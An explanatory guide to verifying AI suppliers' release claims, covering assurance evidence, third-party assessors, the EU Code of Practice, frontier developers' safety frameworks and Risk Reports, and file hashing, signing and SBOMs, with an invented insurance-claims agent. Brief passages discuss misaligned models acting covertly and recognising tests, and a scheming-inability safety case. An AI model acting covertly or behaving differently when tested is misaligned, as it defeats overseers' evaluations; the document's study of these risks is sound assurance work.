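# Checking suppliers' claims about the release of AI components with third-party evidence

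## What a release claim is and who needs to check it

Most AI products contain parts that the company selling them did not make. A firm may license a language model from one organisation, buy labelled data from another and download a free content filter, then sell the assembled product under its own name. A *component* is a model, dataset, safeguard, agent or other piece of AI that one organisation supplies for use in another's product or operations. The *supplier* is the organisation that makes the component or passes it on, and makes claims about it. Nobody has a full list of who supplies whom. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 and found links among about 9,700 organisations, but this count leaves out private deals.

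A *release condition* is something that had to be true before the supplier approved a component for release, or that must stay true for the approval to hold. A *release claim* is the supplier's statement that a named version of the component met its release conditions. *Assurance evidence* means the test results, records, reviews and logs that someone offers to support that claim. A *third party* is a person or body that neither supplies nor buys the component and does not answer to the supplier. An *assessor* is a third party that examines the evidence and reports a conclusion, whether it is called an auditor, evaluator or external reviewer.

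### An invented example

The companies and figures in this example are invented. An insurance company wants software that reads each incoming insurance claim, compares it with the policy and proposes a payment or a refusal. Its claims department, the buyer, chooses a claims-handling agent, a program that uses a language model to work through a task in several steps and operate other software. The vendor that sells the agent did not train the language model. The agent sends its requests to a hosted model, meaning one that runs on computers controlled by the AI laboratory that built it. The vendor and the laboratory are both suppliers.

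The vendor tells the buyer that it released version 4.2 of the agent because the serious-error rate on English-language insurance claims was below 0.1% in a stated test with a named filter switched on. The vendor also says that it retests after any change of model.

The error rate only had to be low enough before release, but the other conditions must keep holding afterwards, and the vendor does not control all of them. A technician at the buyer can switch the filter off because it slows things down. Customers may start writing in Spanish. The laboratory can change the hosted model overnight, and the vendor can only retest if it finds out. In each case, the vendor's statement still accurately describes version 4.2 at release, but the approval no longer covers what the buyer is running.

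### Process, results and safety

A buyer who reads the vendor's sentence quickly may come away believing three separate things, each of which needs its own evidence.

In one kind of release claim, a process claim, the vendor claims to have followed its release procedure. This means that someone ran the test before the release date, someone with authority reviewed and approved the result, and staff actually retest when the model changes. Dated records, approvals and interviews can support such a claim, but they cannot show that the procedure was good, since a company can follow a poor procedure faithfully.

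The results claim is narrower, namely that version 4.2, set up as described, made a certain number of serious errors on a certain set of cases. The evidence for it is the test cases, the agent's outputs and the scoring rules. The scoring rules matter a great deal. If the vendor counts a wrongful refusal as serious but an underpayment as minor, the rate of serious errors drops without any change in the agent.

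Pieces Technologies sold hospitals an AI tool that summarises patients' conditions, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (a rate of seriously wrong or misleading outputs) below 1 per 100,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the Texas attorney general alleged the company's figures were probably inaccurate, and that the company denied it. For five years, the settlement requires Pieces either to disclose what any such metric means and how it calculated the figure, or to engage an independent auditor whose findings support the claim, according to Mondaq's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*.

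Chance also limits what a result can show. If the vendor's agent made one serious error in a test of 2,000 insurance claims, its measured error rate would be 0.05%, half the limit. An agent with a true rate of 0.2%, twice the limit, would do that well or better about 9% of the time.

Then there is the safety claim, that the component is acceptably safe for this buyer's use. No single record establishes it. Someone has to argue that the test cases resemble the buyer's own post, that 0.1% is tolerable given what an error does to a policyholder, and that the filter will stay on. Engineers in other safety-critical industries call a worked-out argument of this sort a safety case. Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, give it four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence, and the scope within which it is valid. (Signatories of the EU Code of Practice write a related justification,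 the Model Report, when they release a high-risk general-purpose model.)

A supplier can have a sound test result and still mislead customers about how well its product will work for their purposes. Workado, an American company, advertised its detector for AI-written text as 98.3% accurate. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), that figure came from tests on academic writing, but Workado promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other plain text. On non-academic text, the best accuracy on record was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of AI-written passages. The FTC's final order requires the company to have competent and reliable evidence for an accuracy claim when it makes the claim, and to keep that evidence.

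ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international glossary for testing and certification, has terms for the same divide. Verification confirms that a claim is true, while validation confirms that it is plausible for a specific intended use. An assessor can verify past events and existing results, so verification suits process claims and results claims. A safety claim concerns future use, so an assessor can at most validate it.

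Records of process are still needed. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents an assessment method that examines both how an organisation developed a system and what the system produces, because the two give "complementary but incomplete signals" of quality. In the invented case, a test score gives little indication of whether the vendor will notice the next model change, while a record of prompt retests after earlier changes gives more.

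### Who does the checking

ISO/IEC sorts checks by who performs them. A first-party check comes from the organisation that provides the component, as when the vendor tests its own agent. A second-party check comes from someone with an interest in using the component, as when the claims department runs the agent on last year's files before signing the contract. A third-party check comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the component.

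An outsider hired to check a claim counts as a third party only if it is independent, meaning free from another organisation's control or authority. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a consultant who acts on the vendor's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work, and investors in a product also fall on the first-party side. Payment is a harder question, because an auditor can be free of the vendor's control and still want the vendor to hire it again next year.

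AI researchers define "third-party" differently. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, reserves the term for independent evaluators and calls those under contract "second-party". Kim and colleagues require only that a third party come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. A buyer who reads that a component passed "third-party evaluation" should therefore find out who chose the evaluator, who paid, and who could have stopped publication.

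### What the buyer, the insurer and the auditor need

The buyer has to decide how it will use the agent, including whether the agent should handle storm damage as well as stolen bicycles, and above what sum a person should review its proposal. A general verdict on the agent does not settle these questions, which is why *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) defines assurance to include whether a system is appropriate to the specific use and setting. The paper uses "third-party AI" to mean AI that comes at least partly from outside the organisation deploying it. The buyer also has the most to lose from a careless answer, since it deals with the policyholders and, in a regulated trade, with the regulator.

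A second insurance company, a liability insurer, is considering whether to cover losses that the agent's mistakes cause, and it needs to set a price and terms. If the agent handles 50,000 insurance claims a year, a serious-error rate of 0.1% means 50 serious errors. At $4,000 each, the expected loss is $200,000 a year. If the true rate is 0.2%, the expected loss is $400,000. The liability insurer can manage some uncertainty about the rate by charging more or by writing the release conditions into the policy, such as no cover when the filter is off or notice within a week of any model change. Uncertainty that it cannot price is a bigger problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether, and argues that audits of the underlying models would let insurers see risks that they otherwise cannot.

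The auditor needs a conclusion it can defend, perhaps years later and in court, so it tends to make narrow statements, such as "the vendor's records for version 4.2 show one serious error in 2,000 cases, under these scoring rules, with this filter on." A careful auditor will avoid saying "the agent is safe." The most defensible conclusion may therefore leave out what the buyer most wants to know, and the buyer has to complete the argument using what it knows about its own business.

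### Why the supplier's documents are not enough

The cheapest check is to read what the supplier has written. This is often the only check a small buyer can afford, and the supplier knows its component better than anyone else. But even a careful reader will run into problems, some of which arise even when the supplier is acting in good faith.

Some details are confidential for good reason. A full description of how the filter works would help a fraudster get past it, and if a vendor published its test cases, they would soon end up in the training data of the models it wants to test. Brundage and colleagues accept that many safety and security details should stay private, and conclude that publication alone cannot produce well-founded trust. They propose that outsiders examine the private material under secure conditions and publish their conclusions, using four AI Assurance Levels to show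 how much the auditor relied on the company's own statements.

Readers also see only what the supplier chose to include. The supplier may have run the agent on five sets of cases and reported the best one. Powell and Oswald, who interviewed 28 people in government, industry and academia, found that the usual documents often fail to separate claims from evidence, and that suppliers tend to promote the product when they should be explaining its limits. Readers of a long free-form document can easily be convinced by the evidence it presents and miss what it leaves out. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that report on their own AI risk management. Few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether the controls they documented matched practice.

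Even honest staff at a supplier with a launch date want the test to pass, and they will look harder for mistakes in a failing score than in a passing one. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, name confirmation bias and conflicted incentives as reasons why developers' own safety cases can be weak. They reviewed one such case from outside and raised new concerns that affected its scope and its usefulness for decisions. An independent review is worth paying for only if the reviewers also have access and competence. Outsiders with no stake in the answer may lack the access to find it, and Powell and Oswald warn that a review by people without the necessary skill or diligence becomes a rubber stamp that falsely reassures everyone.

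The longest-running problem is that suppliers form a chain, in which the buyer relies on the vendor and the vendor relies on the laboratory. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain that developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them, while users may not know about those failures. They suggest that the most likely reason suppliers do not pass on warnings is commercial confidentiality. A supplier may also be unaware of a risk it has created, or the risk may arise only when two components are combined. In the invented case, a filter that the vendor tuned to the old model's phrasing might let the new model's mistakes through, even though both components had passed their own tests.

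Workado's case shows how little checking a claim may receive as it passes down a supply chain. Students in Norway built the model behind its detector for an undergraduate thesis and posted it online with their test results. According to the FTC, Workado neither built nor adjusted the model, and did not test it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model it builds on. In the case of the claims-handling agent, an auditor who examines only the vendor must either obtain evidence from the laboratory or state that the conclusion assumes the laboratory's claims are true.

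### Hashes and digital signatures

Good evidence is useless to a buyer if it describes a different file from the one they received, or if someone has edited the evidence since it was produced. Two standard tools help with these problems.

A *hash* is a short value computed from a file, commonly 64 letters and digits long. The same file gives the same hash on any machine, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a sound hashing method, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. An assessor who records the hash of a test report can therefore check years later whether a document from the vendor is that same report. The hash does not disclose the report's contents, so the vendor can give the buyer the hash of a confidential report and show the report only to the assessor. Neither vendor nor buyer can hash a hosted model, because its files never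 leave the laboratory's control.

A *digital signature* ties a statement to whoever signed it. The signer has two matching keys, which are in effect very large numbers, and keeps the private key secret but makes the public key available to everyone. Software combines the private key with the hash of the statement to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. A statement with such a signature is called a *signed statement*. If the vendor signs its release claim for version 4.2 and includes the hash of the test report, anyone with the signed claim can detect a later switch to a more favorable report, because the new report's hash won't match.

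The buyer still has to be sure that the public key belongs to the vendor and that nobody has stolen the private key. A signature doesn't prove that what the vendor signed, such as an error rate, is true. It also doesn't prove when the vendor signed, because the signer can write any date.

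## How suppliers write down the conditions of release

A digital signature fixes the wording of a release claim but doesn't make a vague claim more precise. What an assessor can check depends on what the supplier wrote down before, during and after the decision to release. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models produce the most detailed records, partly because regulators have started to ask for them. An ordinary vendor can use the same structure without writing hundreds of pages.

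### The records behind a release decision

Suppose the vendor of the claims-handling agent does this well. In September it writes down that the serious-error rate must be below 0.1%. In October it runs the test and records that the filter was on. The head of risk, who has no sales target, signs the approval in November, and customers receive an account of the decision with the product. The order matters because a vendor that sets its threshold after seeing the score can always choose one that the score meets.

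The EU Code of Practice asks for much the same from frontier developers. Providers of general-purpose models can voluntarily follow the Code to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and its Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable models. The chairs who led the drafting say they had only about 5 to 15 companies in mind, in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

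Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, each signatory starts with a Framework, a standing document that contains its criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The company sorts risks into tiers, outlines the safeguards each tier would need, and estimates when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier it has reached. It must confirm the Framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. Every later revision needs a version number, a date and an explanation, so an assessor can check whether a criterion changed between the test and the release.

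The chapter also keeps the people who profit from a release separate from those who monitor its risks. In the arrangement it treats as sufficient, the executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their models create. Another executive, who must not run research or products, monitors how they handle those risks. A board committee oversees the process, and an internal audit team or similar body tells the board whether the process is adequate.

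### What goes into a Model Report

The Framework covers a signatory's models in general. The signatory also gives the EU AI Office a Model Report for each model it releases. Measures 7.1 to 7.3 and 7.7 of the chapter set out most of what this involves.

Measure 7.1 requires the company to describe the model's architecture, capabilities and tendencies, how the company trained it, and how people have used it and are likely to use it. The company must list the model's versions and explain how their safeguards and risks differ. It must also specify how it wants the model to behave, including which principles take priority, which topics the model should refuse, and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request). An assessor needs these details to know exactly what the rest of the report covers, because two versions of a model can share a name but have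 different safeguards.

Under Measure 7.3, the company must provide as evidence all the evaluation results that bear on the model's systemic risks, together with the tasks, the scoring method and the steps it took to draw out the model's full abilities. The word "all" rules out reporting only the best result. The company also compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from a model whose abilities testers have fully drawn out, which gives some idea of how much the safeguards reduce the risk. It must describe the limits of each safeguard and explain its assumptions about how customers will build the model into their products. A few randomly chosen inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation let the AI Office judge whether the company has interpreted the scores correctly.

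Under Measure 7.7, the AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, and the company may redact only what national security law requires it to. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late. The company can therefore finish writing up its test details after the launch, but it must still send, without delay, an interim report that includes its reasons for proceeding.

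### The reasons for proceeding

Measure 7.2 covers those reasons and comes closest to a full statement of a release claim. It requires a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The company must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and how it made the decision.

A safety margin is the gap between a component's test result and the limit its supplier has set, and it is needed because tests can be wrong. The claims-handling vendor had one serious error in 2,000 cases, a rate of 0.05% against a limit of 0.1%. A standard calculation at 95% confidence puts the upper end of the plausible range at about 0.24%, so the vendor has not shown that it has any margin. The margin also has to allow for differences between the test and real work, such as policyholders attaching blurred photographs, and no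 formula gives the right amount for that.

Frontier developers have a harder problem, since many of the risks they worry about aren't expressed as rates. For example, they may need to judge how far a model is from being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, once tried to use a fixed sixfold buffer. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company dropped it in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to say precisely how large a buffer should be. It replaced the number with informal estimates of how further development would affect capabilities. These estimates may well be more honest, but they are harder for an outsider to check.

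The second requirement, to list the conditions under which the justification fails, is probably the most useful one for people outside the company. The claims-handling vendor would list a disabled filter, insurance claims in Spanish and a change to the hosted model. A buyer can watch for all of these without ever seeing the test data. A condition such as "a material change in the risk environment" would be much less use, because the buyer and the vendor could disagree for months about whether it had happened. (If a listed condition does occur at a frontier developer, Measure 7.6 calls for an updated report.)

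Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, shows how this can work for a complicated argument. Its section on misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, breaks the case into numbered claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they would struggle to do harm unnoticed. The section then lists limitations, including the possibility that Claim 1 is wrong or that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the company accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 did. A reader who finds new evidence of covert capabilities therefore knows how much of the argument it could undermine.

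Listing a condition of release is useful only if someone would notice when it wasn't met. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and it first deployed models with these filters in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in its August report that the filters had not been running on some of its traffic until April 2026. The gap affected platforms on which about 50,000 contractors rated the models' answers. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that the gap lasted so long because a single internal setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging of alerts. When Anthropic later ran the conversations through another model and had people review the suspicious ones, it found no clearly worrying misuse.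 It still raised its estimate of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible", partly because it now thought similar undiscovered problems were more likely. A supplier that lists filters as a condition of release should also state where they are running and how it knows.

Under the last part of Measure 7.2, the company describes how it decided to go ahead with the release, whether outsiders had a say, and whether and how independent evaluators influenced the decision. The company does not have to name the person who approved the release, although an assessor would want to interview that person.

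### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Under it, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the threats the company considers, the evidence about what its models can and tend to do, and the safeguards in place on a stated coverage date. It then assesses the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. The company must also review earlier reports and describe noteworthy cases where its practice departed from what it had written.

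Anthropic's own experts draft the report, and colleagues look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any deployment plans that depend on it can go ahead. After approving the report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body in the company's governance. But if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Under the policy, two identifiable people make each decision, which is more than many suppliers offer, but one of them is also responsible for the company's commercial success.

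The Risk Reports are not tied to the release calendar. When Anthropic releases a new model, it already publishes a system card describing the model's tests, behaviour and safeguards. It wants the Risk Reports to be more thorough than the cards and to stay applicable for several months. The reports also cover some models that the company uses only internally, which have no public release to accompany. If Anthropic publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model.

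This schedule makes sense for a company assessing its overall risk, but it can confuse a customer who wants to know about one model. The August report covered the situation on 15 July, so anyone who bought access to Claude Mythos 5.2 in November had to rely on the system card. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares that card with a stock-market filing from the following day. In the card, Anthropic wrote that it did not think Mythos 5.2 had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, though it was uncertain. In the filing, it wrote that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Both statements can be true, because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, but a customer who read only one could easily get the wrong idea about the other.

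The threshold is hard to apply even for people with a lot of access. The research organisation METR examined confidential material for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic writes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it revised the wording in both April and July 2026. thezvi expects AI companies to change or get around a threshold whenever a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He accepts that a company should sometimes relax its rules, but thinks it should need a much stronger reason when a decision is pending. Because the wording can change, a claim that a model "did not meet the threshold" can only be checked if it names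 the version of the policy.

The public reports also have gaps. Anthropic may redact text to comply with the law, to protect intellectual property or privacy, or to keep dangerous information from spreading. Since July 2026, its policy has required it to disclose each redaction in the public version, and it aims to give a brief reason. The contents list of the February 2026 report, for example, has "[Appendix redacted]" between two headings. Readers can see from such a marker that something is missing, but they can't tell whether it would change their minds.

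Someone other than the redactor has to read the hidden text to judge whether the redactions are justified. For its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic (2025) showed all the redacted passages to METR and to an internal review team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the public version of the February 2026 report lacked five passages that METR had read. Under its current policy, Anthropic also gives at least 200 employees the complete text, so that some of them can object if the public version is misleading.

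### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the state laws

The other two leading American developers tie their decisions more closely to individual models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses similar "critical capability levels" and calls for a review of the safety case before an external launch if a model has reached certain levels. Both companies publish cards for their major models.

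A criterion of this kind can delay a release when the evidence is inconclusive. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI had not shown that Astra was dangerous, but a release condition that puts the burden of proof on the supplier should still delay a release in such a case.

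Company frameworks used to be purely voluntary, but lawmakers have since built on them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use of their models. As enacted in 2025, it also requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, stating the model's intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and explain how far third-party evaluators were involved. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that bring it close to the Californian law. Its requirements take effect in January 2027.

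California can fine developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The penalty also gives developers a reason to promise less in their frameworks, since they would then have fewer commitments to violate.

Anthropic now has both a Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework, which its transparency page lists together. The policy refers readers to separate frameworks for the requirements of laws such as SB 53. Nathan Calvin objects that the compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal deployments, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A company may want to keep the two documents separate so that it can set ambitious goals without risking a fine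 for missing them. But the buyer then needs to ask which document a supplier means when it claims to have followed "our safety framework".

### How specific the frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much these documents commit developers to. They scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process. For each of the 780 scores, they quoted the framework and gave their reasons so that readers could check their judgement.

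Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, so they also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best practice in the group on every criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median developer scored 20%.

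Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Developers often wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development and left it unclear who had the final decision, so an assessor can't establish whether they kept such a promise.

The study graded only what companies had written down, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The scores also show whether a commitment is present but don't measure how good it is.

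Part of it is also out of date, because Anthropic rewrote its policy completely in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July. The 34% belongs to a text that is no longer in force, and it is hard to guess what the new one would score. The rewrite added the regular Risk Reports and a procedure for external review, but it dropped a central promise. According to GovAI, Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. The company now argues that if it paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace, and that it cannot follow its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. The study's criticism of discretionary language still seems to apply, at least in part, since Anthropic describes the goals in its new safety roadmap as public targets and "not hard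 commitments".

### What reaches the customer

The vendor of the claims-handling agent usually receives a model card or system card, some technical documentation and usage terms. It does not receive the laboratory's Model Report, which goes to the AI Office. The Code calls for a public summary of that report only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

A model card briefly describes a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. A system card tends to be longer and also covers the model's safeguards. Either can be very informative, but the results come from the supplier's own setup. If the laboratory tested the model with its own filter and the vendor's agent reaches the model without that filter, the published results may not apply.

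The Code's transparency chapter adds a Model Documentation Form. The provider fills it in once, and the form marks which items are for the AI Office, which are for national authorities and which are for companies that build on the model. It covers the model's name and release date, the kinds of input and output it handles, its licence, its acceptable uses, how to integrate it, and its training. This information helps the vendor's engineers connect the agent to the right model. But the form has no place for the results of safety tests, the reasons for release or the conditions that would invalidate those reasons.

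Usage terms set out what a customer may and may not do. Customers can easily mistake them for a statement of what the supplier has tested. The laboratory's terms might allow its model in insurance software even though the laboratory has never tested it on an insurance claim. As with Workado's text detector, customers may then rely on tests that don't cover their use.

Somebody summarises the conditions of release at every step, so the most important assumption can disappear without anyone lying. For example, a laboratory might tell the AI Office that the risk is acceptable because a particular filter runs on its servers, assuming that customers don't give the model access to payment systems. In the system card, this might become a paragraph about "layered safeguards", and in the vendor's sales material, "a leading model with state-of-the-art safety". The buyer's claims department then connects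 the agent to its payment system.

The Code can't fully fix this, because its safety chapter covers models, not the products other companies build with them. Signatories should consider the foreseeable ways others will integrate a model, but they can't assess an agent that doesn't exist yet. The vendor can reduce the loss by attaching the laboratory's document, with its date and version, instead of paraphrasing it, but the vendor also has to write a release claim for its own product.

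### Turning a vague claim into a checkable one

Suppose the vendor's brochure reads: "Our latest claims agent is highly accurate. It exceeds industry standards on extensive real-world data under realistic conditions, and it has robust safeguards. Our safety team has approved it for insurers." An assessor could spend a month at the vendor's office and still be unable to show that any of this is false. The table gives a rewritten version, field by field, with invented details.

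| Field | Brochure | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Version | "Our latest claims agent" | Agent 4.2, build of 28 September 2026, with the hosted model under the exact version name that the laboratory uses |
| Measure | "Highly accurate" | Serious errors per insurance claim; an error is serious if the agent proposes to refuse a valid insurance claim, or to pay over $500 too much or too little |
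| Threshold | "Exceeds industry standards" | Below 0.1%, fixed on 1 September 2026; result: one serious error in 2,000 cases (0.05%; upper limit at 95% confidence, 0.24%) |
| Test set | "Extensive real-world data" | 2,000 closed home and motor insurance claims from 2025, in English, drawn at random from two insurers' files; hash of the test file attached |
| Settings | "Realistic conditions" | One attempt per case, no reruns; standing instructions version 17; agent can read policies but cannot make payments |
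| Safeguards | "Robust safeguards" | Payment filter 2.3 on for every request; agent stops if the filter does not respond |
| Permitted use | "For insurers" | Proposals on home and motor insurance claims in English, up to $20,000; a person confirms every refusal |
| Approver | "Our safety team" | The head of risk, by name, who does not report to the head of sales |
| Date | None | Test on 5–9 October 2026; approval on 2 November 2026 |
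| Expiry | None | 2 May 2027, or earlier if the hosted model, the filter or the standing instructions change |

The second version is longer and less flattering. An assessor can check every row, for example by rescoring a sample of the cases or asking the head of risk what she read before she signed. The claims department can also see that the approval would no longer cover the agent if it were connected to the payment system.

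Writing the claim out like this also makes its main weakness, the small test, easy to see. The vendor could fix this by testing 10,000 cases and allowing at most four serious errors, because an agent with a true serious-error rate of 0.1% would pass only about 3% of the time. But an agent with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would fail more often than not. With 30,000 cases and at most 20 serious errors, the same agent would pass about 92% of the time, and an agent at the limit would still pass less than 4% of the time. Somebody has to pay experts to score all those cases, so the vendor and the buyer may reasonably accept less certainty, as long as the claim includes the level of certainty.

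The vendor cannot vouch for every field. For example, it knows the version of the hosted model only by the laboratory's name for it, and the laboratory could change the model without changing the name. The claim should mark that entry as the laboratory's statement, so that an assessor knows whom to ask.

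## Matching the evidence to the component actually delivered

An accurate test report can still be worthless to a buyer whose copy of the component differs from the one tested. Copies with the same product name can differ because someone uploaded the wrong file, retrained the model slightly after the test, or stored its numbers at lower precision to save money.

The insurance company receives the claims-handling agent's program and its payment filter, a small model, as files that it installs on its own servers. It can check these files with near certainty, using free tools. The large language model stays on the laboratory's servers, so for that part the company has to rely on promises, statistics or special hardware.

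### Hashing and signing the files

The payment filter consists mainly of *weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training. If the vendor's testers include a hash of the weights of filter 2.3 in their report, the buyer can compare it with the hash of the weights it received.

Besides the weights, a model's folder holds settings files and a file that controls how the model splits text into pieces. Editing one of these can change the model's behaviour without touching the weights, so the vendor should hash every file. A match still means little if the buyer got the hash from the same web page as the model, because an attacker who could replace one could replace the other.

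A digital signature solves that second problem. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool computes a hash for each file in the folder, writes the hashes into a list and signs the list. The vendor can sign with its own private key or use Sigstore, a free service that ties the signature to a login, such as a company e-mail address, and records it in a public log. The buyer uses the same tool to recompute the hashes, compare them with the list and check the signature.

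A valid signature shows who signed, but not that the filter works. The buyer must check that the signer is who it expected, because anyone can sign a tampered model under their own name. Someone could also alter the files after installation, so the buyer should check the signature again whenever its servers load the model.

### Recording how the files were made

A signature covers only the finished files. The buyer can't use it to check what went into the filter or whether the vendor's testers examined the shipped version. For that, the buyer needs a record of the files' history, which engineers call provenance.

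SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), another OpenSSF project, specifies what such a record should contain: the system that produced the file, the inputs and settings it used, and the hash of the result. At Build Level 1, the record only has to exist. At Level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs it instead of the developers. At Level 3, the service also keeps its signing key inaccessible to the developers whose software it builds, which makes the record much harder to forge.

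SLSA was designed for ordinary software and fits models imperfectly. With some care, a second build of the same software gives an identical file, so an outsider can check the record by repeating the build. But training a large model can take weeks, and a second run usually gives slightly different weights. An assessor can confirm that the record is authentic and that the listed datasets exist, but can rarely confirm that those datasets produced those weights.

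With a framework called in-toto, the vendor signs a plan that lists the steps, such as training, testing and packaging, and who may carry out each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the hashes of the files that went in and came out. The buyer's software then checks that the right people signed and that the files leaving one step are the files entering the next. If the testers examined one build of the filter and the packaging team shipped another, the check fails. But the framework can't detect a tester who signs the record without running the test, so an assessor still needs to see the raw outputs.

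### The G7's ingredient list for AI

These checks only help if the buyer knows which parts the product contains. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of a product's parts. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published minimum elements for an SBOM for AI, which adds models and datasets to the usual list of software. The elements are voluntary, and their main purpose is security. In its announcement, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI expects such lists to shorten the response to vulnerabilities. A company that learns of a flaw in a model can look up which of its products contain that model.

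The elements fall into seven clusters: metadata about the list, properties of the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance indicators. The metadata includes the digital signature of the list's author, who does not have to be the company that made the component.

Four kinds of information in the models cluster help a buyer match evidence to a component:

- **Hash.** The list gives the hash of the weights or other model files and the method used to compute it. An author who has no access to the files should write "unknown", as the vendor would have to do for the laboratory's model.
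- **Version.** This is the identifier that the model's producer uses to mark a change. If the producer gives none, the author again writes "unknown".
- **Timestamp.** The date is that of the model's most recent update, but the guidance also allows the official release date here. The two could be weeks apart, and a buyer who sees only one date may not know which it is.
- **Lineage.** The list should identify any earlier model from which the producer made this one, for example by further training. Lineage has no element of its own and sits within the general description of the model.

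None of the seven clusters records who approved the release or on what conditions. The closest elements are the intended application area, the security controls and any cybersecurity certifications. The vendor's list can therefore show that the agent has a payment filter, but it has no element for recording that the approval depends on the filter being on. The performance indicators cover areas such as uptime and resistance to manipulation, and none is meant for an error rate on insurance claims. These gaps make sense in a document about cybersecurity, but they mean that a complete SBOM isn't evidence that a release was sound.

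Two months later, on 29 July, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from 13 other countries published new general rules for SBOMs. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) adds hashes and the author's signature to the minimum and calls for a new SBOM with every new version of the software. SBOM authors must also distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding, which gives the buyer something specific to ask about.

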